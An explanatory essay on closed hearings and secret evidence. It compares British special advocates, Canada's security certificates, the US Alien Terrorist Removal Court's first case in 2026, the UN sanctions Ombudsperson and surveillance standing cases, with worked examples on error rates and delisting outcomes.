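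In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the rule did not automatically cover an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. The rule does not cover deportation, because the European right to a fair trial does not extend to decisions about whether a foreigner may stay, but it does cover decisions to detain someone during the deportation case. A suspect facing a curfew may therefore have a stronger right to know the allegations than one facing removal from the country, although removal will often do more harm.

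### Canada after Charkaoui and Harkat

Canadian ministers use security certificates to detain and deport non-citizens as security threats. A judge decides whether each certificate is reasonable. Adil Charkaoui, a permanent resident from Morocco, challenged the system because the judge could rely on secret evidence that no one had contested on his behalf. In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that this was unconstitutional and gave Parliament a year to fix it. Parliament responded by adding special advocates in 2008. In Charkaoui's second case, also in 2008, the court ruled that the intelligence service had to keep its original notes and give the judge everything it held on him, including material that did not help its case.

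Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian whom Canada accused of links to terrorism, then challenged the new system. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in *Canada v Harkat* (2014), but told judges to apply it strictly. The person must receive an "incompressible minimum" of information about the case. If ministers cannot provide that without endangering security, they must withdraw the evidence, even if the case then collapses. Judges should also readily let special advocates contact the person after reading the secret evidence, and refuse only if the government shows a real risk of a leak.

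The court also declined to give the intelligence service's informants the near-absolute anonymity that police informants have. In 2015 Parliament passed a law protecting the identities of intelligence informants, which makes it harder for a special advocate to ask whether an informant had a reason to lie.

### Whether special advocates change the result

Special advocates have been among the system's harshest critics. In 2011, when the government proposed to extend closed hearings to ordinary lawsuits, 57 of them called such hearings "inherently unfair". They objected above all to the limit on their contact with the people whose interests they represent. They also complained that the government disclosed material late, that they could rarely call experts or witnesses, and that they had no good way to search earlier closed judgments.

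Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who had chaired the immigration commission, carried out the official review of the 2013 Act, published in 2022. He agreed that the advocates needed better support but did not recommend abolishing closed hearings. In its response, the government accepted the need for better support and kept the procedure. Neither the review nor the response establishes how often special advocates win. The annual reports under the Act count applications and judgments, which can't show whether an advocate's argument changed the outcome.

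A good advocate can find errors without the client's help. In 2006 a special advocate acting in two cases noticed that the government had linked the same false passport to a different man in each. The suspects couldn't have spotted this, since neither knew what was in the other's file. The government's lawyers and officials should have spotted it but didn't. The error came to light only because the same advocate happened to be in both cases, which supports the advocates' complaint that they could not easily search earlier cases.

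Canada offers something closer to a success rate. Ministers issued new certificates against five men in 2008, after Parliament had created special advocates. Three of the certificates failed:

- Charkaoui's collapsed in 2009, when ministers withdrew evidence rather than disclose it;
- Hassan Almrei's failed later that year;
- Mahmoud Jaballah's failed in 2016.

Before 2008, judges found certificates against four of the men, all except Charkaoui, to be reasonable. When special advocates took part in the later cases, the courts again upheld the certificates against Harkat and Mohamed Mahjoub, but the findings for the other two men changed.

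These are only five cases, and the government's evidence had also aged and the second *Charkaoui* ruling had opened up more of the intelligence files. But apart from the judges, special advocates were the only people outside the government who could use those files to test the case. The results suggest that a judge who reads a one-sided file is a weaker check than one who hears someone argue against it.

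British results are less encouraging. Of the roughly 16 foreigners whom Britain detained without trial after 2001, only a Libyan known as M seems to have won his appeal outright. But the government needed to show only reasonable suspicion, so an advocate could weaken its case considerably without defeating it.

### The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's rules

The U.S. Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court in 1996 to deport non-citizens based on classified evidence, but the Justice Department did not use it for 30 years. In *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case* (2026), Vladeck, a law professor who has studied the court for years, suggests that doubts about its constitutionality are a big part of the reason.

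*The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the two stages of a case under the statute. In the first, the government files a sealed application, which a judge considers without the person taking part. The judge grants the application if there is probable cause to believe that the person is an "alien terrorist", as immigration law defines the term, and that an ordinary deportation case would endanger national security.

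The second stage is a public hearing, where the government must prove that its case is more likely true than not (a preponderance of the evidence). This is lower than the "clear and convincing evidence" standard in an ordinary deportation case against a permanent resident. The person can attend, bring evidence and question witnesses, and can have a court-appointed lawyer if they cannot afford one. But they can't exclude evidence on the ground that the government obtained it illegally.

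The judge reads the classified evidence alone. The government must write an unclassified summary, and the judge decides whether it is good enough for the person to prepare a defense. If it is not, the government gets one chance to improve it. If the second version also fails, the case normally ends. It continues without a summary only if the judge finds that the person's presence in the country and the release of a summary would each likely cause death, serious injury or serious and irreparable harm to national security.

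The American version of a special advocate appears only at this point, and only for some people. Rule 13 of the Alien Terrorist Removal Court requires the judge to appoint a "special attorney" when a permanent resident "is denied an unclassified summary", although Vladeck and others have described permanent residents as receiving one automatically. The attorney may read the classified information and challenge its truth, but faces a fine or prison for passing it on to the person or their other lawyers.

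| | Britain | Canada's security certificates | Alien Terrorist Removal Court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has an advocate | Most people facing a closed hearing | Anyone named in a certificate | Permanent residents whom the judge has denied a summary |
| What the person must learn | Enough to give effective instructions, except in deportation and some other cases | Enough to be reasonably informed of the case | Enough to prepare a defense, unless the judge finds that this would be too dangerous |
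| Contact once the advocate has read the secrets | Only with the court's permission, which advocates rarely seek | With the judge's permission, which should be easier to get | The attorney may not reveal the secrets |
| If the government will not disclose enough | The court can bar it from using the evidence | It must withdraw the evidence | The case ends, unless the judge finds that this would be too dangerous |

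The European court wanted detainees to have both a summary and an advocate, because the advocate needs instructions from someone who knows the allegations. Congress gave permanent residents a statutory right to a special attorney only when they do not get a summary. Those with a special attorney therefore have no summary to base instructions on, which is the situation where the European court thought advocates could do least.

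People who are not permanent residents get no special attorney. Vladeck points out that they could be deported without learning why if the judge finds a summary too dangerous. He thinks the hardest cases would be people who have long, lawful ties to the United States but not permanent residence.

He also sees advantages in the court. Its judges are ordinary federal judges with lifetime appointments, whereas immigration judges work for the Justice Department. A federal appeals court can review its decisions. The appeals court must normally accept the judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, but it can look at the facts afresh if a permanent resident received no summary of the secret evidence.

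### The first case

On July 15, 2026, the Justice Department filed its first application, targeting Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan who lived in Texas as a permanent resident. Her son and son-in-law had pleaded guilty over an Islamic State-inspired plot to carry out a mass shooting on Election Day in 2024. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, according to Raymond's (2026) *Afghan woman deported from US in first use of secretive terrorism court*.

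The next day Chief Judge Joan Ericksen heard the government's lawyers in private, and nobody gave sworn testimony. Ericksen's order, which Vladeck reproduces, records that she had questions about how the alleged acts fitted the legal provisions the government relied on. She gave the government until July 22 to add to its application, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Attorney General submits first case ever to Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026). She later granted the application, and the FBI arrested Haji Zada on July 28.

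The first public hearing took place two days after the arrest. Beck (2026), in *Dispatch*, describes how Ericksen asked the government's lead lawyer, Hayden O'Byrne, to explain the allegations in plain English. He said that Haji Zada was an alien terrorist. She asked him to elaborate, and he said much the same thing. When she asked a third time, he read the unclassified summary almost word for word.

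According to the summary, Haji Zada had pledged loyalty to the Islamic State, supported the plot, taught her children the group's ideology and planned to move them to territory it controlled, without her husband's knowledge. In court documents described in NPR's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan* (2026), prosecutors alleged that the family had sold furniture, computers and two vehicles to pay for the attack, and that she had signed a contract to sell their home.

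This is far more than Khalid learned. Someone accused of selling a house to fund an attack can explain why they sold it and name the estate agent. The claim that she had pledged loyalty would be harder to answer without a date, place or witness. Her lawyers objected that the summary was only a few paragraphs long. It might have met the British minimum, since it named the group and the plot, but it was vague about what her support involved.

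Haji Zada had two lawyers from the federal public defender's office, one with a security clearance and one waiting for a clearance. The government still refused to show them the classified evidence without a court order, according to Law & Crime's *'Pillars of due process'* (2026). In a motion for access, the lawyers argued that the statute gives every respondent a reasonable opportunity to examine the evidence, and that the Constitution requires at least letting cleared lawyers read it.

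Ericksen told the government that she would presume the defenders could see the classified evidence, and that it would need a "pretty strong reason" to change her mind. The government may have had the better argument on the text of the statute. If every cleared defense lawyer could read the classified file, there would be little need for a special attorney whom the judge appoints only when a permanent resident has no summary. The defenders' constitutional argument would still stand, and it was probably stronger than their statutory one.

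The government offered the lawyers 177 pages of unclassified material at the hearing. It later put the total at about half a terabyte, Anadolu Agency's *ABD'de oturma izni olan Afgan kişi* (2026) reported. The defenders complained in their *Request for Public Filing* (2026) that the government had marked all the electronic files confidential, so they needed permission to quote from them in public. The lawyers could not use the unclassified material to determine whether the secret evidence was accurate.

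Meanwhile, Haji Zada stayed in custody. The court had planned an August 11 hearing on whether to release her but called it off during the dispute over classified evidence, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Ericksen rescheduled it for August 27. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Order to Confer* (2026) explains that a permanent resident who wants to be released must show that they are unlikely to flee and will not endanger anyone. Haji Zada would have had to prove she was not dangerous while the government kept secret some of its reasons for thinking she was.

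In the same order, Ericksen said she could not find any federal agency with the authority to supervise Haji Zada if the court released her. It was also unclear whether the FBI could hold Haji Zada in a criminal jail when the case was civil. Ericksen postponed the constitutional challenge until both sides had time to write full arguments.

### An ending by agreement

The court never ruled on those arguments. On August 20, Haji Zada conceded that she was an "alien terrorist," agreed to her deportation and gave up her permanent residence. Ericksen ordered her removal the same day, 36 days after the government applied. The documents stayed sealed until September 11, when the Justice Department announced that it had deported her to Afghanistan. According to NPR, prosecutors may not use her admission in criminal proceedings.

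CBS News' *Afghan woman in Texas dubbed an "alien terrorist" is deported* (2026) reports the department's explanation that she chose to leave rather than continue litigating. Her lawyers said she was not endorsing the court by leaving, and that they expected a judge to strike the court down as soon as one had to decide the question.

The concession is weak evidence that the secret case was sound. Haji Zada had been in custody for 23 days without a release hearing. If she had fought on and lost, the judge could not have granted her asylum, and the Attorney General would have decided whether she risked torture in Afghanistan, as Human Rights Watch's *US Activates Long Unused Deportation Court* (2026) explains. She may also have feared criminal charges. A guilty person would have had the same reasons to concede, so the concession does not show that she was innocent either.

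The case did not resolve whether cleared defense lawyers may see classified evidence or whether the court is constitutional. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Public Filings* lists a classified document that the government filed to get its summary approved, but no order whose title indicates a decision on that request.

These questions may stay open for some time. The government chooses which cases to bring, and it can start with people whose relatives have already pleaded guilty. Anyone it detains will be under pressure to settle. In the No Fly List cases, the government could sometimes avoid a ruling by taking the person off the list, and here it avoided one because the person gave up.

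### When nobody can give instructions

Haji Zada could at least sit beside her lawyers and tell them about her house and her children. A person who is missing or does not know about the case cannot do that. Some problems can still be found without the person's help. At the private hearing on July 16, Ericksen noticed a gap between the alleged acts and the law, which required no information from Haji Zada. But if the file had said that Haji Zada met someone on a day when she was in the hospital, nobody in the room could have known that this was false.

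A special advocate at that hearing could have done somewhat better than a judge alone. An advocate has time to search for contradictions, ask what the government left out, check translations and suggest innocent explanations. The advocate could have found the mix-up over the false passport, for example, even if both men had been unreachable.

An example with invented numbers shows how much losing the client's instructions could matter. Suppose judges read 100 secret files, each of which makes the accusation 70% likely, and 30 of the people are innocent. On the files alone, all 100 lose if the standard of proof is more likely than not. If an advocate who has only the file can clear five of the innocent people, the other 25 lose. If an advocate whose clients have seen a good summary can clear 20, only ten lose.

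In the second case, ten of the 80 people who lose, or 12.5%, are innocent. To get a similar error rate from the files alone, a judge with no advocate would have to require about 87% certainty in each case. So the standard of proof should go up when the person cannot answer, but the removal court lowers it while also limiting the person's ability to answer.

Shamima Begum left London for Syria at 15 to join the Islamic State, and the Home Secretary took away her British citizenship in 2019, while she was in a Syrian camp. She could appeal, but she could not speak freely with her lawyers. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that Britain did not have to let her return for the hearing. It suggested pausing the appeal until she could take a proper part, but admitted that this was not a perfect solution because nobody knew how long that would take. She lost the appeal, which went ahead without her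 in Britain and with special advocates handling the secret evidence.

D4, another woman in a Syrian camp, did not know there was a decision she could appeal. The Home Secretary took away her citizenship in 2019 and gave "notice" by putting a letter in her Home Office file. Her lawyers found out the next year, when they asked the government to bring her home. The Court of Appeal held in 2022 that putting a letter in her file was not notice. Parliament then allowed the Home Secretary to withhold notice in some cases, but required the immigration commission to check whether the reasons for withholding it are obviously flawed. This check does not cover the decision to take away citizenship, which is reviewed only if the person appeals, and they may not know about it.

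An advocate for someone like D4 would need another source of facts. One solution is to appoint two lawyers. An open lawyer, who never sees the secret file, would talk to relatives, employers and neighbors and collect records of where the person had been. The special advocate would compare this information with the file. Britain already lets open lawyers write to special advocates, but the person normally has to hire the open lawyer first. If the court hired one instead, the file would stay secret because information would pass only from the open lawyer to the special advocate.

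Relatives may be wrong or have reasons to lie, and contacting them could warn the suspect. They also cannot make the person's choices. An advocate might argue that the client was an informant, which could get the client killed if it leaked, or concede a point the client would have fought. Nobody could have agreed to deportation for Haji Zada as she did for herself.

For the same reason, a loss in the person's absence should not be final. Finality was tolerable for the trust accounts in *Mullane*, but it is too harsh here. Someone who returns to find that an advocate they never met has lost their citizenship case should be able to reopen it, and their next representative should have access to the advocate's notes.

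## The United Nations sanctions list and its Ombudsperson

When the UN Security Council lists someone as linked to Al-Qaida or the Islamic State (ISIL), all governments must freeze the person's money at once and without warning. Since 2009 a listed person has been able to take the case to an Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer who may see secret evidence and question the person about it. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list unless all fifteen members of the Council's sanctions committee want to keep it, or one of them takes the question to the full Council.

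### How a name gets onto the list

The committee consists of diplomats from the fifteen countries on the Security Council. Any UN member state can propose a name and send a statement of the case. The person must be associated with ISIL or Al-Qaida, for example by raising money, recruiting or supplying weapons for them. The Council describes the sanctions as preventative, so a person can be listed without a criminal charge or conviction. Committee members have ten working days to object. If none of them does, the name goes on the list, even if most members know only what the proposing state wrote about the person.

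A single committee member can stop a listing, and some members do ask for evidence. Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026) cites June 2026 news reports that France, Britain and the United States were holding up a request by China and Pakistan to list the Balochistan Liberation Army, an armed group in Pakistan. The three reportedly saw too little evidence of links to ISIL or Al-Qaida. An individual proposed for listing has no such protection unless a government on the committee takes an interest.

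After the UN adds a person to its sanctions list, it publishes a short summary of its reasons. Within three working days, UN staff also notify the person's country of nationality and the country where they believe the person is, according to Charity & Security Network. Those governments are supposed to tell the person. Someone who is in hiding or on bad terms with their government may first learn of the listing from a bank.

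The secrecy is needed because a suspect with a day's warning could empty every account, much as the boat owner in *Sutton* could have sailed away. A freeze also does less permanent harm than a seizure, because the money still belongs to the person and a hearing can follow. But the sanctions have no end date, and some people have lived under them for more than a decade.

### Living on the list

A listed person faces an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. Nobody may give them money or anything of economic value without permission, though governments can release funds for food, rent, medicine and lawyers. A British appeals judge, Stephen Sedley, called people under such freezes "effectively prisoners of the state".

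Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometers surrounded by Switzerland. Once Switzerland enforced the travel ban, he could not leave the enclave for about six years, and the Swiss turned down requests to travel for medical treatment. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of him in 2005 because they could not substantiate the accusations. Switzerland did not tell the sanctions committee this until September 2009, and the committee removed him from the list later that month. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in *Nada v Switzerland* (2012).

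### Yassin Kadi's eleven years

The UN listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, five weeks after the September 11 attacks. The European Union froze his assets two days later. He sued, and a lower EU court dismissed his case in 2005 because it thought it had almost no power to review measures that the Security Council required.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling in 2008. It held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision. The court accepted that a freeze must come as a surprise, so the EU did not owe Kadi a hearing beforehand. But the EU should have given him the reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards. According to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K’s trial*, the authorities had given him none of the information behind the listing. The court annulled the freeze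 but left it in force for three months so the EU could correct its procedure.

The sanctions committee then allowed the EU to give Kadi a summary of the reasons. It alleged, among other things, that:

- he had founded and run the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity that supposedly worked with a forerunner of Al-Qaida;
- he had hired a man with links to Osama bin Laden to run the charity's European offices;
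- he had been a major shareholder in a Sarajevo bank where planning for an attack "may have" taken place;
- he had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists.

Kadi answered in detail in November 2008. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decided before the end of the month to keep him listed. Kadi sued again and won in 2010, and the Commission, the EU governments and Britain appealed. They lost in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), which sets out what the EU owes a listed person:

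- the reasons for the listing, which means at least the UN's summary;
- a chance to reply to them;
- a careful and impartial examination of the reply;
- proof from the authorities, if the person disputes the reasons, that they are well founded;
- a court that checks whether at least one sufficient reason has evidence behind it.

If some evidence must stay secret, the judges still get to see it. They can have a summary given to the person and give the evidence less weight because the person could not answer it.

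The court found the allegation about the Albanian firms too vague to answer, since it did not identify the firms, the dates or the extremists. The other allegations were specific enough, and Kadi had answered them. He said, for example, that he had bought the bank shares for commercial reasons, and he cited audits. The authorities produced no evidence in response, so none of the allegations could justify the freeze. The court held that Kadi did not have to prove the allegations false, but it did not declare him innocent.

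Kadi had petitioned the Ombudsperson, and the committee removed him from the UN list in October 2012, nine months before the ECJ's judgment. The United States kept him on its own sanctions list until 2014. An American court had upheld that listing based on classified material he never saw (European Sanctions, *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II*, 2013).

### From petition to decision

Kadi's victory in 2008 left European governments unable to obey both the Security Council and their own courts. The Council created the Ombudsperson in December 2009, partly in response. At first the Ombudsperson could only gather information and set out observations. In June 2011 the Council added the power to make recommendations and a rule that a recommendation to remove someone from the list normally stands.

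The case of Yassine Chekkouri, whom the committee removed from the list in August 2024, shows how long each step takes. The dates come from the Ombudsperson's report for that period, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (Malanjum, 2024). Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, held the post from 2022.

| Step | What happens | Chekkouri's case |
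| --- | --- | --- |
| Petition | The person, or someone acting for them, asks for removal, and the Ombudsperson sends the petition to the committee | June 23, 2023 |
| Information gathering | The Ombudsperson asks the relevant governments for facts and supporting documents | Ended December 23, 2023 |
| Dialogue | The Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the person, usually in an interview, and checks the answers | Four months, to April 23, 2024 (the standard length is two, with a possible extension) |
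| Report and recommendation | The committee receives the evidence, the arguments and a recommendation | April 23, 2024 |
| Presentation | The Ombudsperson answers the committee's questions | June 21, 2024 |
| Outcome | The name stays or comes off | Removed August 23, 2024 |
| Notification | The person receives the result and a redacted copy of the report | September 6, 2024 |

The Ombudsperson decides afresh, from the information gathered, whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. This does not settle whether the committee was right to list the person originally. A conviction in a national court can count as evidence but does not bind the Ombudsperson.

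The dialogue is the most valuable step because the Ombudsperson can question the person after reading the governments' material, while a British special advocate needs the court's permission to do so. The Ombudsperson may not reveal anything confidential, but can ask where the person was in a certain year or how they know a certain man, and can hear explanations that are missing from the file. Malanjum considered in-person interviews critical for judging whether someone was telling the truth.

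In one case, security concerns kept the Ombudsperson from any direct contact with the petitioner, so he spoke to a relative and a lawyer, who had filed the petition on the person's behalf (Malanjum, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente du Conseil*).

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list unless the committee agrees unanimously to keep it within 60 days of finishing its consideration of the report. But a member who wants to keep the name and cannot persuade the other fourteen can ask for the question to go to the Security Council, and the sanctions continue while the Council decides. A permanent member might then be able to veto the removal. During the office's first decade, the committee never overrode a recommendation and no member sent one to the Council.

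### Who petitions, and who wins

By late March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions. Of the 105 that the committee had decided after the full procedure, it granted 72 (69%) and refused 33. These decisions removed 67 people and 28 organizations from the list. The committee removed another entry in June 2025, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

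The success rate used to be higher. By August 2018, the committee had granted 57 petitions and refused 17, a success rate of 77% (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2018). Between then and March 2025, it granted 15 and refused 16.

Neither the overall success rate nor its fall shows how much of the list is wrong. Suppose 100 people are on a list, 60 of them no longer belong there, and the reviewer never makes a mistake. In every five-year period, half of those who do not belong on the list petition, and so do a quarter of those who do. In the first period there are 30 good petitions and ten bad ones, so 75% succeed. Successful petitioners leave the list, and the rest stay and may try again. In the second period there are 15 good petitions and ten bad ones, so 60% succeed. In the third, about 43% succeed. The rate falls because fewer of the people still on the list are there wrongly, even though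 the reviewer is no stricter and petitioners behave as before.

In this example everybody can eventually petition, but some people on the real list have probably never heard of the office. Malanjum found that listed people knew too little about it and thought this might be one reason so few applied. He received no new petitions in the six months to September 2024 and accepted one in the next six, although roughly 250 people were on the list. In response, he produced a booklet, gave talks in Southeast Asia and looked for lawyers who would work for free. He also discussed with some governments how to tell their listed citizens that they could petition.

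### Independence, missing evidence and unpublished reasons

The Ombudsperson is supposed to take no instructions from any government, but the office depends on the UN Secretariat for staff and money. Malanjum wrote in 2024 that the Secretariat increasingly let him manage his own staff, but that the structural problems remained. He also reminded governments not to "influence or coax" him toward a result. In one case he missed the deadline for interviewing a petitioner because the UN could not pay for the trip, and the committee gave him two more months.

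In March 2025 Malanjum announced that he would leave on October 1, and he warned a petitioner whose case he had just accepted how his departure would affect it. The office has no deputy, and the post was empty for almost a year after the second Ombudsperson left in 2017. During a vacancy nobody can recommend removal, so the rule that protects people after such a recommendation does not help those still waiting for one.

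Governments often send the Ombudsperson little or nothing. In the two cases that finished in the six months to September 2024, seven states did not answer Malanjum. Twenty-two agreements or arrangements let the Ombudsperson see classified material, but the government that holds it still decides what to hand over. A state that wants to keep someone listed takes a risk by withholding evidence, because Malanjum made no assumptions about what the committee had seen earlier. Once a petitioner had given an explanation, he expected governments to counter it with more than the published summary. This pressure works less well when a government withholds evidence that helps the petitioner, as Switzerland did with the result of its investigation of Nada.

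The Ombudsperson's full reports remain confidential. Until 2024 petitioners received only a summary of the information, but a resolution that June gave them a redacted copy of the report whether they win or lose. Malanjum also suggested publishing redacted reports on people removed from the list, although he recognized that governments might then share less information. Publication would show later petitioners what had persuaded him, but outsiders still could not check the refusals, which do the most harm if they are wrong.

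He raised the idea with the committee's chair in October 2024 and planned to pursue it with the next chair, but Council members could not agree on who that would be. They had the same problem in 2026, and that year's chairs were still undecided in early August. When there is no agreed chair, the Council's president for the month takes over the committees (Security Council Report, *July 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). Reforms that need a chair's attention for more than a month are therefore unlikely to get far.

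European judges have raised a more basic objection, that the UN procedure does not provide effective judicial protection. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge and the first Ombudsperson, faced this objection soon after she started. According to a United Nations account of a press conference, she replied that many of the early criticisms had not held up in practice and that she would use her powers as aggressively as she could. The Court of Justice still found the procedure inadequate in its 2013 Kadi judgment. The Ombudsperson can recommend a removal, but cannot order one or award compensation.

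### The other UN lists

People on the Council's other sanctions lists, such as those for Yemen and North Korea, cannot use the Ombudsperson. They can instead apply to a Focal Point, an office in the UN Secretariat that has mostly passed requests on to governments and the relevant committee. Some people have got off these lists through luck. Two were still waiting for an answer when the Council ended the sanctions and dissolved their list (UN Security Council, 2024).

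According to the UN Security Council's *Procedures for delisting*, the Council expanded the Focal Point's role in July 2024, to take effect once the Secretary-General appointed a new Focal Point. It did not extend the Ombudsperson's rule to the other lists, where a recommendation cannot remove a name unless the committee acts.

### Who has to act

Before 2011, any member of the committee could keep a person on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list by refusing to agree to removal. In 2007 Canada asked the committee to remove Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen stranded in Sudan, and the committee refused. It removed him in November 2011, after he had petitioned the Ombudsperson.

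Removal depends heavily on what happens when the committee does not agree. As a rough calculation, suppose each of the fifteen members would independently support a particular removal nine times out of ten. A rule requiring unanimous support would then remove the name only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). Under the current rule, after the Ombudsperson recommends removal, one supporter is enough to prevent a unanimous vote to keep the name, and there would almost certainly be one. Real members follow their allies, so the difference is smaller in practice. But members who have no opinion, or no time to form one, no longer block a removal by doing nothing. Their silence helps the listed person, unlike in Michigan, where accused people who did not respond were found to have committed fraud.

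The rule also changes which side has to produce evidence. A government that wants to keep a name on the list must convince the Ombudsperson or persuade fourteen other countries. The No Fly List has no such requirement, and by April 2024 no one had been removed from it at the final stage.

The default helps only people who petition. Until they do, inaction works against them, because a new name is added if no member objects and then stays on the list. The committee reviews old entries, but all its members must agree before it can remove one on its own initiative. Members do agree when a removal suits them. The Council itself delisted Ahmed al-Sharaa, Syria's interim president, in November 2025, and three months later the committee removed the group he had led.

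One remedy would be to let every listing expire unless the committee renewed it. The EU's sanctions on Russian officials already expire every six months unless renewed. This would protect people who do not know they are listed or cannot write a petition. But a single member could then end the sanctions on a dangerous person by refusing to renew the listing, and the committee has trouble agreeing. France complained in February 2026 that the committee had added only one name in three years, although it added two more in March.

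A safer remedy would be for the Ombudsperson to review some entries without a petition, starting with the oldest. The same default would apply to the result. Relatives and lawyers could supply some of the facts when the listed person is missing, as they did in Malanjum's case. But the office would need far more money and staff. The committee decided five cases in the year to March 2025, and at that pace reviewing all 250 or so people on the list would take about 50 years.

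## Complaints by people who cannot learn whether they were watched

Someone whose calls an intelligence agency records may never find out, whereas a person on the UN list will sooner or later hear about it from a bank or a border guard. The person being recorded can still make payments and board flights, so no official has to explain a decision to them. They can only suspect that they are being watched, and American and European courts disagree about whether suspicion is enough to start a case.

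### Five things that had to happen

In July 2008, on the day a new surveillance law took effect, a group of American lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations sued to block it. The law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their conversations with Americans. The plaintiffs regularly spoke to people likely to interest the government, such as relatives of terrorism suspects. Some had started flying overseas to talk to them in person.

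In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4 for lack of standing, the rule that later defeated most of TransUnion's customers. Justice Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The injury the plaintiffs feared depended on five things: the government would have to target one of their contacts, use this law rather than another, get a court's approval, succeed in intercepting communications, and catch a conversation with a plaintiff. Their travel costs did not count, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come.

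Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought interception was about as likely as most things people expect to happen. A simple calculation supports his view. If each foreign contact had only a one in five chance of leading to an interception, and the chances were independent, a lawyer with ten such contacts would have an 89% chance of at least one interception (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Alito also rejected letting officials tell the judge in private whether they were watching the plaintiffs, because a terrorist could then sue and learn the answer from whether the judge let the case continue. He thought the law would still face review in other ways, partly because prosecutors had to notify defendants before using evidence from the surveillance. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been notifying defendants when the surveillance had only led them to other evidence. The first notice went out in October 2013,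 eight months after the ruling.

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked an order that made Verizon's business arm hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could show that the surveillance program affected it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the program was unlawful. Without the leak, the organization would probably have lost on standing, as it had before.

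### The court that hears only the government

Alito's other safeguard was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of ordinary federal judges whom the Chief Justice selects. It sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. To tap an American's phone, the FBI must show the court probable cause that the person is working for a foreign power. Under Section 702, the judges review, normally once a year, the rules that agencies follow when they choose targets and search what they have collected, but they do not approve individual targets.

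Judges also hear requests for ordinary search warrants without the other side present, but the suspect usually learns of the search and can challenge it at trial. Few targets of intelligence surveillance get that chance. The Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The inspector general then picked 29 other applications to check. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors. The Justice Department later judged almost all of these errors minor. The sample was not random, but the review found problems that no target could have complained about.

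Since 2015 the court has had a panel of outside lawyers with security clearances, called amici curiae ("friends of the court"), who can argue for privacy and civil liberties. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that inappropriate. A 2024 law extended this duty to the yearly Section 702 reviews but limited the amici to issues the court identifies. It also requires the court's lawyers to write an analysis of the weaknesses in applications to target Americans. Amici have no client and cannot appeal, and only the court can send a question up for review.

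The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* reports that amici now comment on every yearly review. One warned that checks on people entering the country could expose the identities of Americans, and the court then restricted what the NSA may pass on. An outside lawyer can therefore improve a general rule, but is less likely to spot a false statement about one person because, like a special advocate without instructions, the lawyer cannot check it with that person.

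### The European approach

In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that let officials open mail and tap phones without always telling the people affected. They could not show that they had been watched. The European Court of Human Rights granted them standing anyway, because otherwise the secrecy of the surveillance would have made it impossible to challenge.

The lawyers then lost their case because the court accepted that the state could withhold notice, since surveillance depends on secrecy, and thought Germany's independent oversight was good enough. Germany's own constitutional court had already ruled that officials must tell people afterwards that they had been watched, once doing so would no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance.

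In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights set a general rule for when people can complain about secret surveillance without proving they were watched. Zakharov, a publisher, complained that Russian phone companies had to give the security service direct access to their networks. Applicants must first show that the law could affect them, for example because it covers all phone users. If they have no effective remedy in their own country, the threat of surveillance is then enough, but if they have one, they must also show that their personal situation puts them at risk. Russian courts required proof of interception, which Zakharov could not get, so the European court heard his case. It ruled against Russia.

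Under *Zakharov*, people can bring a case more easily if they have no other remedy. In *Clapper*, Alito wrote that the lack of another remedy made no difference, even if nobody else could sue. The European rule also gives governments a reason to set up a good complaints body, because having one keeps some cases out of the European court.

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body approved the warrants. But it was satisfied with Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, where people can complain without having been notified that they were watched. The judges thought such a remedy could sometimes protect people better than notification, which only helps those whom the agency can identify and is willing to tell.

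### Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal

In 1977 James Malone, an antiques dealer in Surrey, discovered by chance that the police were tapping his phone. Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained* describes how the Home Office then planned a panel that could not tell people whether officials had tapped their phones, but could assure them that any tapping was proper. Parliament created the resulting tribunal in 1985, and it never upheld a complaint. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal replaced it in 2000.

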